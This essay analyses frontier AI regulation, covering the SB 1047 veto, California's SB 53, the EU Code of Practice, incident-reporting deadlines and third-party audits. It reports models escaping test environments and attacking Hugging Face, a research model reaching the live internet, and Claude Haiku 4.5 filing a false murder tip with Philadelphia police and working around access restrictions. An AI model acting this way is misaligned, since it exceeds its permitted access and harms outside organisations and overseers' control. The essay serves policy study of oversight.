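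Developers would also have submitted their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill protected whistleblowers, placed duties on companies that rented out the computing power for large training runs, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the scheme. Legislators softened it late in the process, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

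Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Linklaters' *A delicate balance* quotes OpenAI's argument that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". Several leading Democrats sided with most of Silicon Valley against the bill, which a Democratic senator had introduced, as SiliconANGLE's *Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) reported. Advocacy groups and Hollywood figures supported it, as CFO Dive noted, and so did the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

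Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate AI based on the cost and computation needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

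Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that a state had no role in regulating AI. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also pointed out that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks.

Newsom's two objections seem to conflict, since one implies that the bill covered too few models and the other that it imposed too much on the models it covered. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom really thought the bill too narrow and suspected a political calculation after heavy lobbying. That may be true, but the two objections are consistent if risk depends on use, because size is then a poor guide to which models are dangerous and which precautions they need.

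But the point about basic functions was overstated. SB 1047 put duties on model developers to prevent mass casualties and other disasters. A shop that used a model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill. Developers would probably have passed on some of the cost, but they would have done the safety work for each model rather than each use.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later also suggests that he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about what triggered them. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so its fullest duties depend on size even more than SB 1047's did. It takes no more account of where people use a model than SB 1047 did. But SB 53 relies on disclosure, while Tran lists mandatory audits, a shutdown mechanism and liability for catastrophic harm among the requirements of SB 1047. The Senate passed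 an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none.

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, calls SB 1047 heavy-handed and SB 53 a better first step. Its main criticism of SB 53 is that a fixed compute threshold will eventually miss powerful models, which is close to Newsom's criticism of SB 1047.

### Harms that rules on use come too late for

*Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper that OpenAI published more than a year before the veto, contains the main argument against relying on regulation of use. According to the paper, dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities are hard to stop from spreading. A regulator who waits until a model is used may therefore learn about a dangerous capability at the same time as the people who want to exploit it.

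Open-weight models are the clearest case, because nobody can recall them. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, a medical regulator can order the hospital to switch it off. But if an open-weight model can help someone make a pathogen, an order to delete it won't remove the danger, because the hospital will obey but the people the regulator is worried about will keep their copies.

Supporters of use-based rules can answer that governments should protect the points where an attack becomes physical. For example, governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would help no matter which model the attacker had used. This is a serious alternative for biological weapons, as long as nearly every supplier takes part. It helps less against cyberattacks, because the attacker needs only a computer and millions of organisations must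 each repair their own software.

The other part of the argument is that models can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses them. Until recently this was mostly a prediction. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after someone gave them internet access by mistake. Both incidents harmed organisations that were not customers and had not agreed to take part in a test.

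### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Another incident followed on 20 September, when OpenAI was training a research model on search tasks. The model was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web, but it gained limited access to the live internet and used a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not do this. The company stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any internal work in which those models used tools.

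OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and said it expected to need others as AI develops. Condon (2026) counted it as the company's second halt in three months, after one that followed the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards and no internet access, but the public learned this only from an announcement on 23 October (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

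Rules on use would have been little help here. The model had no customers, and the task was not in any of the AI Act's eight areas. In Britain, the training run would have fallen outside every sector regulator's remit. ChatGPT and the public API kept running throughout, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, so an official who monitored only products would have seen nothing unusual. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company planned to release it.

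Still, the incident only partly supports the case for earlier rules. It was less serious than the July attack. In September, Condon quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still calling that attack "the most severe event we've seen". The decision to pause was also OpenAI's own. SB 53 had been in force for almost nine months and almost certainly applied to the company, but it did not prevent the incident, and it contains no power to order a pause. A compute threshold can bring the right company under the law at the right time, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on the duties the law imposes.

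The pause is also indirect evidence about open weights. OpenAI could stop work within days because it controlled every authorised copy of the model. If it had published the weights and then discovered the same behaviour, a pause would have affected only the copies on its own computers.

A legislature could try to repair the use-based approach by treating internal research as a regulated use, for instance by adding "running an AI agent with access to tools during training" to a list like the EU's. But students and small companies do this every day with weak models, so the legislature would need a measure of compute, capability or company size to specify which agents it meant.

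### The four triggers applied to two developers

Developer A, the imaginary company whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, has revenue of $2 billion and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. It keeps its weights private. Suppose Developer B has grown since its first distilled model and now has revenue of $100 million. It has distilled a new model with abilities similar to those of Developer A's model, using 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP in all, about a seventeenth of Developer A's total. It plans to publish the weights.

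| Trigger | Developer A | Developer B | When duties can start | What the trigger misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: California's 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | When training begins | Capable models trained with less compute |
| Compute: the EU's 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | No presumption | When the developer knows it will pass the threshold, often before training | The same models, though fewer of them |
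| Capability: designation by the European Commission | Already covered by compute | Covered if officials learn of its abilities and designate it | After tests on a finished model, possibly after release | Dangerous behaviour during training; models nobody has tested |
| Company: California's $500 million revenue test, added to compute | Covered by the fullest duties | Not covered | The calendar year after revenue passes the figure | Small developers; rich laboratories with no sales |
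| Company: proposed $1 billion research-spending test | Covered | Not covered | When the company plans the spending | Small developers |
| Use: the EU's high-risk list | Customers covered if they build or use listed systems | The same, for anyone who downloads the model | When a listed system goes on sale or into use, from December 2027 | Training, most internal research and criminal misuse |

Every trigger in the table can cover Developer A or its customers, and several apply before its model is finished. Only a capability trigger treats the two models alike, which is right if regulation should depend on what a model can do. But the Commission would have to learn of Developer B's model in time. If it designated the model a month after publication, Developer B would have to assess and reduce risks that it could no longer control.

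Developer B would have some duties in the EU before then, because its model is well above the 10^23 FLOP that indicates a general-purpose model. But it would be exempt from most of the documentation rules if it published the model under a free and open-source licence. It would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but people couldn't use either to determine whether the model can help make a weapon.

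Lower spending thresholds do not solve the problem either. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, has no compute threshold and covers companies that have spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation. Developer B's model cost about $5 million to train at 2024 chip rental prices, so it would just about meet the single-model threshold. But the company would have to spend as much as its entire annual revenue to meet the $100 million threshold.

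Governments can combine triggers, and the AI Act already uses compute, capability and use for different duties. Companies then have to run several systems at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that meet legal compute thresholds, while its older Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds. Running both is extra work, but each trigger suits a different job. Company-wide rules can cover internal research, and medical or banking regulators can cover products. These can operate alongside the two-stage use of compute and capability tests that Heim and Koessler favour.

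To cover Developer B, a legislature would have to add a duty that applies before anyone publishes weights. For example, it could require a short set of tests for dangerous abilities on any open-weight model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and a full evaluation only if the results were worrying. Training such a model costs about $700,000 at 2024 prices, so the rule would apply to some universities and start-ups whose models are harmless. A developer in a country without the rule could still publish a similar model for anyone to download.

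## Writing disclosure and incident-reporting duties

The American state laws mostly require the developers they cover to publish some documents, send others to officials in confidence and report certain accidents within days or hours. The EU gets similar documents through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show some other way that they meet the AI Act's duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

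### From model cards to statutory reports

The transparency report grew out of the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a page or two with each trained model, describing its intended uses, its data and how well it worked for different groups of people. Their examples were a program that detected smiles in photographs and another that scored online comments for toxicity. Each program did one job, so the card's writer could state the job and test how well the program did it.

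Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so the documents describing these models have grown longer. OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4, published in March 2023, ran to about 60 pages, much of it about what might go wrong. But companies still decided what to include and when to publish. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

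Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a developer can put everything California's SB 53 requires into a system card or model card, formats that were already in use. The statute adds a minimum list of contents, a deadline and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

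### What a developer writes, and when

Developer A, the imaginary company with a model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and $2 billion in revenue, must produce all the documents that SB 53 requires. The first is a safety framework, which it must publish and follow. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. Developer A must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

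The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Lawmakers left the standard of care to the company. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage such risks.

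Developer A must publish a transparency report by the date it releases a model or a substantially modified version of one. Every frontier developer's report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. This basic report can fit on one page and need not mention danger. Because Developer A is large, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part.

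Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it has given the state in writing, Developer A sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency. These summaries, which the public never sees, are the state's main regular source of information about models that a company uses but has not released. The word "any" leaves a gap, because a company that carried out no assessment would have nothing to summarise. Still, its published framework must describe how it assesses internal use, so an official could notice if the summaries never came.

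All these documents depend on what managers know and decide to write down, which is the reason for protecting employees who disagree with them. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act, and may not punish them for doing so. Employers must tell staff about their rights and keep an anonymous channel, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. At large developers, anyone who uses the channel gets monthly updates, and directors hear about the concerns every quarter. An engineer in another department who finds the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people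 who report suspected breaches of the law, though much of what might worry that engineer could be legal.

New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act in the final negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included such protections in its legislation. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025.

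| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports in 2027, frameworks in 2028 | August 2025; fines possible a year later |
| Safety framework | Public; yearly review | Public, on California's model | Public, on California's model | Full text to the AI Office within five working days of completion; yearly review |
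| Report on each model | Public, by the date of deployment | Public, by the date of deployment | Public, by the date of deployment | Full text to the AI Office, normally by the date of release |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | No separate document |
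| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The same state agency, and the attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |
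| Imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours | 24 hours, to police or a public safety authority | No separate deadline |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel | No provisions | Reporting process | EU directive; yearly reminder to staff |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | In the AI Office's copy, only those that national security law requires |

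Apart from the annual audit in Illinois, the three American laws impose nearly identical duties (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). New York gave its new office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so officials there can add detail without returning to the legislature.

The European and American designs differ more in who can read the documents. A signatory of the EU Code gives officials nearly everything but has to publish only a summary, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California the framework and transparency report are public, but a company can redact them before anyone outside sees them. It has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the original material for five years. Officials in Brussels can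 therefore more easily compare what a company planned with what it did than officials in Sacramento can. Journalists, academics and rival firms can see more under California's rules.

The Code also obliges signatories to describe how they intend a model to behave, as the Centre for the Governance of AI notes. If something goes wrong, readers can then compare the model's behaviour with what its developer intended. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

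### What counts as an incident

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four branches:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

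Three of these apply only after harm, usually serious harm, has occurred. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not have to be reported until someone was hurt. Only the branch on deception works as an early warning.

In a short report, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the event, and whether it involved internal use. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same four items for Illinois, and IRMI, which publishes reference material on insurance and risk, lists them for New York. Members of the public can also report incidents.

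The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers smaller harms. It includes a single death, serious damage to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code, signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. They send updates at least every four weeks while the problem lasts, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

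The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models shows how high California's reporting threshold is. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no public estimate of the damage is close to $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack only if the models had deceived the company in order to escape, and in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. A model can break out of a test environment through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. In Europe, a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model would be much more likely to count as a reportable incident.

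### The false tip in Philadelphia

A smaller incident that summer is more useful for examining the deadlines, because outsiders know most of its dates. At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it sells to businesses. The test sent the model to random web pages to make up example tasks and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect information about open homicides. The model filled in the site's form as if it were a witness, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near a real street named on the page, and submitted it.

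Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive", according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Those instructions did not rule out submitting a form. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, while reviewing old test transcripts. It had begun the review in July with its cybersecurity tests and left tests it considered lower-risk until the end. Anthropic shut down the test the day it found the submission but did not tell the police until 7 October, a date CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives. The department had not known about the tip until then, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false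 tip* (2026) reported, and called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic made the case public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited a flaw in a server, worked around access restrictions or submitted forms it should not have. Anthropic said that these had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified every government agency involved. It thought the model had only been producing example content. That may well explain what happened, but a detective reading the form could not have told an example from a real statement.

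None of the laws would have required Anthropic to report the tip. It led to no death, injury or theft of model weights. The model gave false information to the police, but it did not deceive its own developer to escape monitoring, so the provision on deception does not apply either. Haiku 4.5 may not meet the legal definition of a frontier model, which depends on training compute that Anthropic has not published. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois had not begun, and their definitions would probably give the same result. The EU's broader definition does not cover the false tip either, because it caused no serious harm.

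New York's first version of the RAISE Act came closest to covering the event. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the Act's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". A lawyer could have argued that the model went beyond Anthropic's task when it invented a witness. But the event also had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm, and a tip in a spam folder is weak evidence of that. The 2026 amendment later replaced this definition.

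Suppose, however, that the tip had qualified everywhere and that every rule had been in force. The deadlines would then have been as follows.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Discovering the incident | 28 September | 13 October |
| Illinois, 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 28 September | 1 October |
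| New York, 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred | 28 September, or 7 October if the determination came at the end of the review | 1 or 10 October |
| EU Code, 15 days | Learning of the model's involvement | 28 September | 13 October |
| American states, 24 hours | Discovering an imminent danger to life | 28 September | 29 September |

The two 72-hour rules start the clock at different points, which matters a great deal in this case. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois clock starts when the developer has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, and Anthropic had those facts once it read the transcript. New York's governor said the clock starts when the developer has "made or reached the determination", in a memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid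 Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Anthropic told the police that it had contacted them as soon as its technical review was complete. If a company may wait for its own review before making a determination, it can delay New York's deadline by nine days in a case like this one, or more if the review is slow.

Anthropic disclosed the tip in time for California's deadline and, at best, six days late for Illinois's. But neither reporting period would have started during the 72 days when nobody at the company knew. The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 loosely describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident, which would have put it on 2 August, eight weeks before the discovery. No company could meet a deadline that passed before it discovered the incident, and the enacted version sensibly counts from discovery. However, this gives developers more time to report if they are slow to look through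 their records.

A 24-hour notice would have been just as late. If detectives had read the tip in July and made a violent arrest because of it, the danger would have passed long before the 24 hours began. The ordinary reports, due within 15 days, would also have gone to the wrong place to help the police, because a company only has to send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to anyone in Philadelphia. Federal rules may fill part of this gap. The White House has told AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), although filling in a public web form does not fit that term well.

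### What disclosure has produced so far

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of how much developers publish. Researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover topics such as training data, energy use, risk assessments and how customers use the model. California's policy report took its low figures for openness about risk reduction and impact from the index's 2024 edition. Bommasani, the report's lead author, helped create the index.

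| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The averages are a poor guide to the trend. In 2024 the researchers let companies submit information, and the companies disclosed much that had not been public. For 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added several secretive companies. But Meta's score also fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, and the new indicators are unlikely to explain all of that, since IBM scored 95 on them. IBM does not compete at the frontier, which may make openness easier for it. Among the leading developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

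The latest edition of the index came out about three weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it measures mostly voluntary disclosure. The index's results support the case for a mandate, since openness rose under academic pressure and then fell back. They do not show whether a mandate works, and a future edition might not either, because many indicators concern subjects that SB 53 does not cover, such as labour and energy. A company could comply fully with the law and still score badly.

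Most reviews of the published frameworks also predate the laws, including the one in which Stelling and colleagues gave such low scores. The Future of Life Institute saw frameworks become fuller as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the deadlines improved coverage more than precision.

There are no official figures on incidents in SB 53's first year. The Office of Emergency Services starts publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, according to Reason Foundation, and the bill itself, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Some officials may already know more, because the state can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Because the definition of a reportable incident is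 so narrow, the first summary could be almost empty, and an outsider would not be able to tell whether dangerous events were rare or had mostly fallen outside the definition.

Most of what the public learned about incidents in 2026 came from voluntary disclosures. Anthropic published reports in July, September and October, and OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. Both companies may have disclosed more because they expected regulation, or because the affected organisations already knew about the incidents. A government that relied only on the reports required by law would probably have missed the year's most informative events.

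### The case for mandated transparency

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the conservative think tank AEI, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A duty to publish testing methods doesn't go out of date the way a prescribed test would. Bailey also values transparency laws because they hold developers to safety commitments, which matters after the retreat from voluntary pledges to pause.

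Singer and colleagues add that companies have most of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk management and lets the government check the evidence. They present the law as a first step. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, and they want the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Three people connected with their report have since joined organisations with an interest in the outcome. One writer went to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI. Still, the report's main recommendation on incidents would mean more work for the companies.

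Mandated disclosure also has unusually wide political support. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, has since endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. A sceptic could take the companies' support as a sign that the duties are too light to trouble them, but companies might also support the duties because compliance costs little and they prefer one standard to several.

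### Objections and replies

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The analysis argues that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities, verified compliance and institutions to check both, and that the vetoed SB 1047 would have done better on several counts.

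This criticism of SB 53 is slightly unfair. A large developer must comply with its framework as well as publish it, so its stated intentions become legal duties, and falsely claiming compliance is a separate violation. The transparency report must also include results. But the criticism is correct that SB 53 gives nobody the routine job of checking. An official who reads that Developer A ran its pathogen tests and found no serious risk cannot tell from the report whether the tests were any good.

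Making the framework binding discourages precise commitments. A company can break a promise to pause training when a model reaches a particular score, but not a statement that it "may consider" pausing. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as "High", and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards at that level. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Whoever was right, the dispute gave developers' lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording.

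Companies wrote vaguely before any of these laws existed, but a legislature or regulator can reduce the vagueness by requiring specifics. The EU Code already does this to some extent by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each model, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. New York's new office could use its powers in a similar way. This would sacrifice some of the flexibility that Bailey and others value, since officials would have to decide which measurements matter.

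Disclosure can also expose secrets. A detailed account of how a company tests its models for biological weapons risks could help someone get around its safeguards or reveal its methods to competitors. Anthropic's October report reasonably withheld the names of most of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid revealing weaknesses in their systems.

Lawmakers have tried to protect companies' secrets mainly through redactions, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* summarises as covering proprietary and security-sensitive details, and through confidential channels to officials. These protect real secrets well enough, but a company decides for itself what counts as a trade secret, and readers can't judge whether a redaction is justified. The EU's arrangement is better because officials hold the complete version and can question the omissions, though it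 requires people to trust the AI Office with material they will never see.

The narrow definition of an incident is easier to fix. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses as well as crashes. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report confidentially to a system run by NASA, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A state could do something similar for AI by accepting a short confidential form for events like the Philadelphia tip and applying the full reporting duties only to severe ones. Companies would object to the volume of reports, and an emergency agency with few AI specialists might struggle to find the important ones among thousands. But so far the risk in California is that the agency receives hardly any reports.

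Late discovery is harder to address, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company a reason not to look. Anthropic found the tip only because it chose to reread old transcripts, and it got a week of bad publicity as a result. A developer that never checked would have had nothing to disclose. SB 53 requires the framework to explain how a company identifies critical safety incidents, so a regulator could press for regular reviews of test logs and ask how long they take. California's form already has a field for the date of the incident, so officials could calculate the delay in each reported case.

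## Auditing developers' claims

California's law doesn't assign anyone to routinely check whether Developer A's published safety claims are true. In an audit, an outsider checks them.

The idea predates the laws by several years. In April 2020, nearly 60 people from about 30 organisations published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). AI companies were promising to be safe and fair, but outsiders had no good way to check whether they kept their word. The paper called on companies to make "verifiable claims", statements specific enough for others to gather evidence for or against them. One of its ten recommendations was a task force on third-party auditing, because it was not yet clear how such audits should work or who should pay for them, and there is still no agreement on who should pay.

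Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI in 2020, has since founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, he and his colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Higher levels need deeper access and cover more of the company. At level 4, which is still a research project, auditors would check continuously, with methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and his colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

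### How an audit runs

Suppose Developer A states in its transparency report that its model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. An auditor can't do much to check this claim until the auditor and the developer agree on what it means. They might restate it as a claim that novices who used the model in a laboratory exercise got no further than novices who had only a search engine, and that the developer tested the same version that customers received. Or they could agree on a broader claim, such as that the developer followed its whole safety framework.

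The company also needs an auditor with enough knowledge and no stake in the result. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators who understand frontier models and how tests can mislead, and who neither own shares in the company they are evaluating nor depend on it financially or operationally.

Before an audit starts, the auditor and the company agree on which documents the auditor may read, whom it may interview, which models it may test and what the company may remove from the published report. The auditor also has to show that it can keep secrets. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

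To examine the pathogen claim, the auditor would read the plan for the experiment and check that staff wrote it before they saw the results. It would count the company's test runs and ask about any missing from the report. It would also interview the scientists without their managers present and run its own tests on the model.

Sometimes an auditor accepts a company's conclusion but finds its evidence inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed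 if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

The auditor then writes its report, the company marks what it wants to withhold, and the public sees the rest. Readers need to know which findings depend on material they cannot see. METR's reviewers tried to point out every such finding in their *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the same argument by Anthropic.

### What each level of access can establish

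What an auditor can find out depends largely on the access it gets. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box: queries only | Send requests and read the answers | That the model can do something harmful | Whether better requests would reveal more |
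| Grey-box: some internal signals | Also see, for example, the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Where the model comes close to a harmful answer | Most of what happens inside the model |
| White-box: the weights | Train the model further, trace its internal activity and design stronger attacks | A much better estimate of the most the model can do | How the company built the model and how it uses it |
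| Outside-the-box: company records and staff | Read code, training data, internal test results and plans, and interview employees | Whether the company did what it claims | Anything that nobody recorded or mentioned |

A tester can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by, for example, getting it to explain a forbidden laboratory step. Proving through queries that the model lacks the ability is much harder, because a week of failed requests shows only that those requests did not work. A tester who has the weights can train the model on a few relevant examples and see whether the ability appears. This test matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further.

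The last row of the table matters more for most claims in a safety framework. Nobody can find out by questioning a model whether managers approved its release before seeing the test results, or whether the company protects its unreleased weights.

Developers reasonably worry that giving auditors access creates new opportunities for theft. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can study the weights without taking a copy. The auditor can work in a secure room at the company, or send programs that run on the company's own machines and return only the results. These arrangements remove most of the risk to the weights, but an auditor's employee who has read about a new training method can still leave with that knowledge.

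Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that access is not enough by itself, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators also need expertise and tests that other people can repeat.

### The Illinois audit duty

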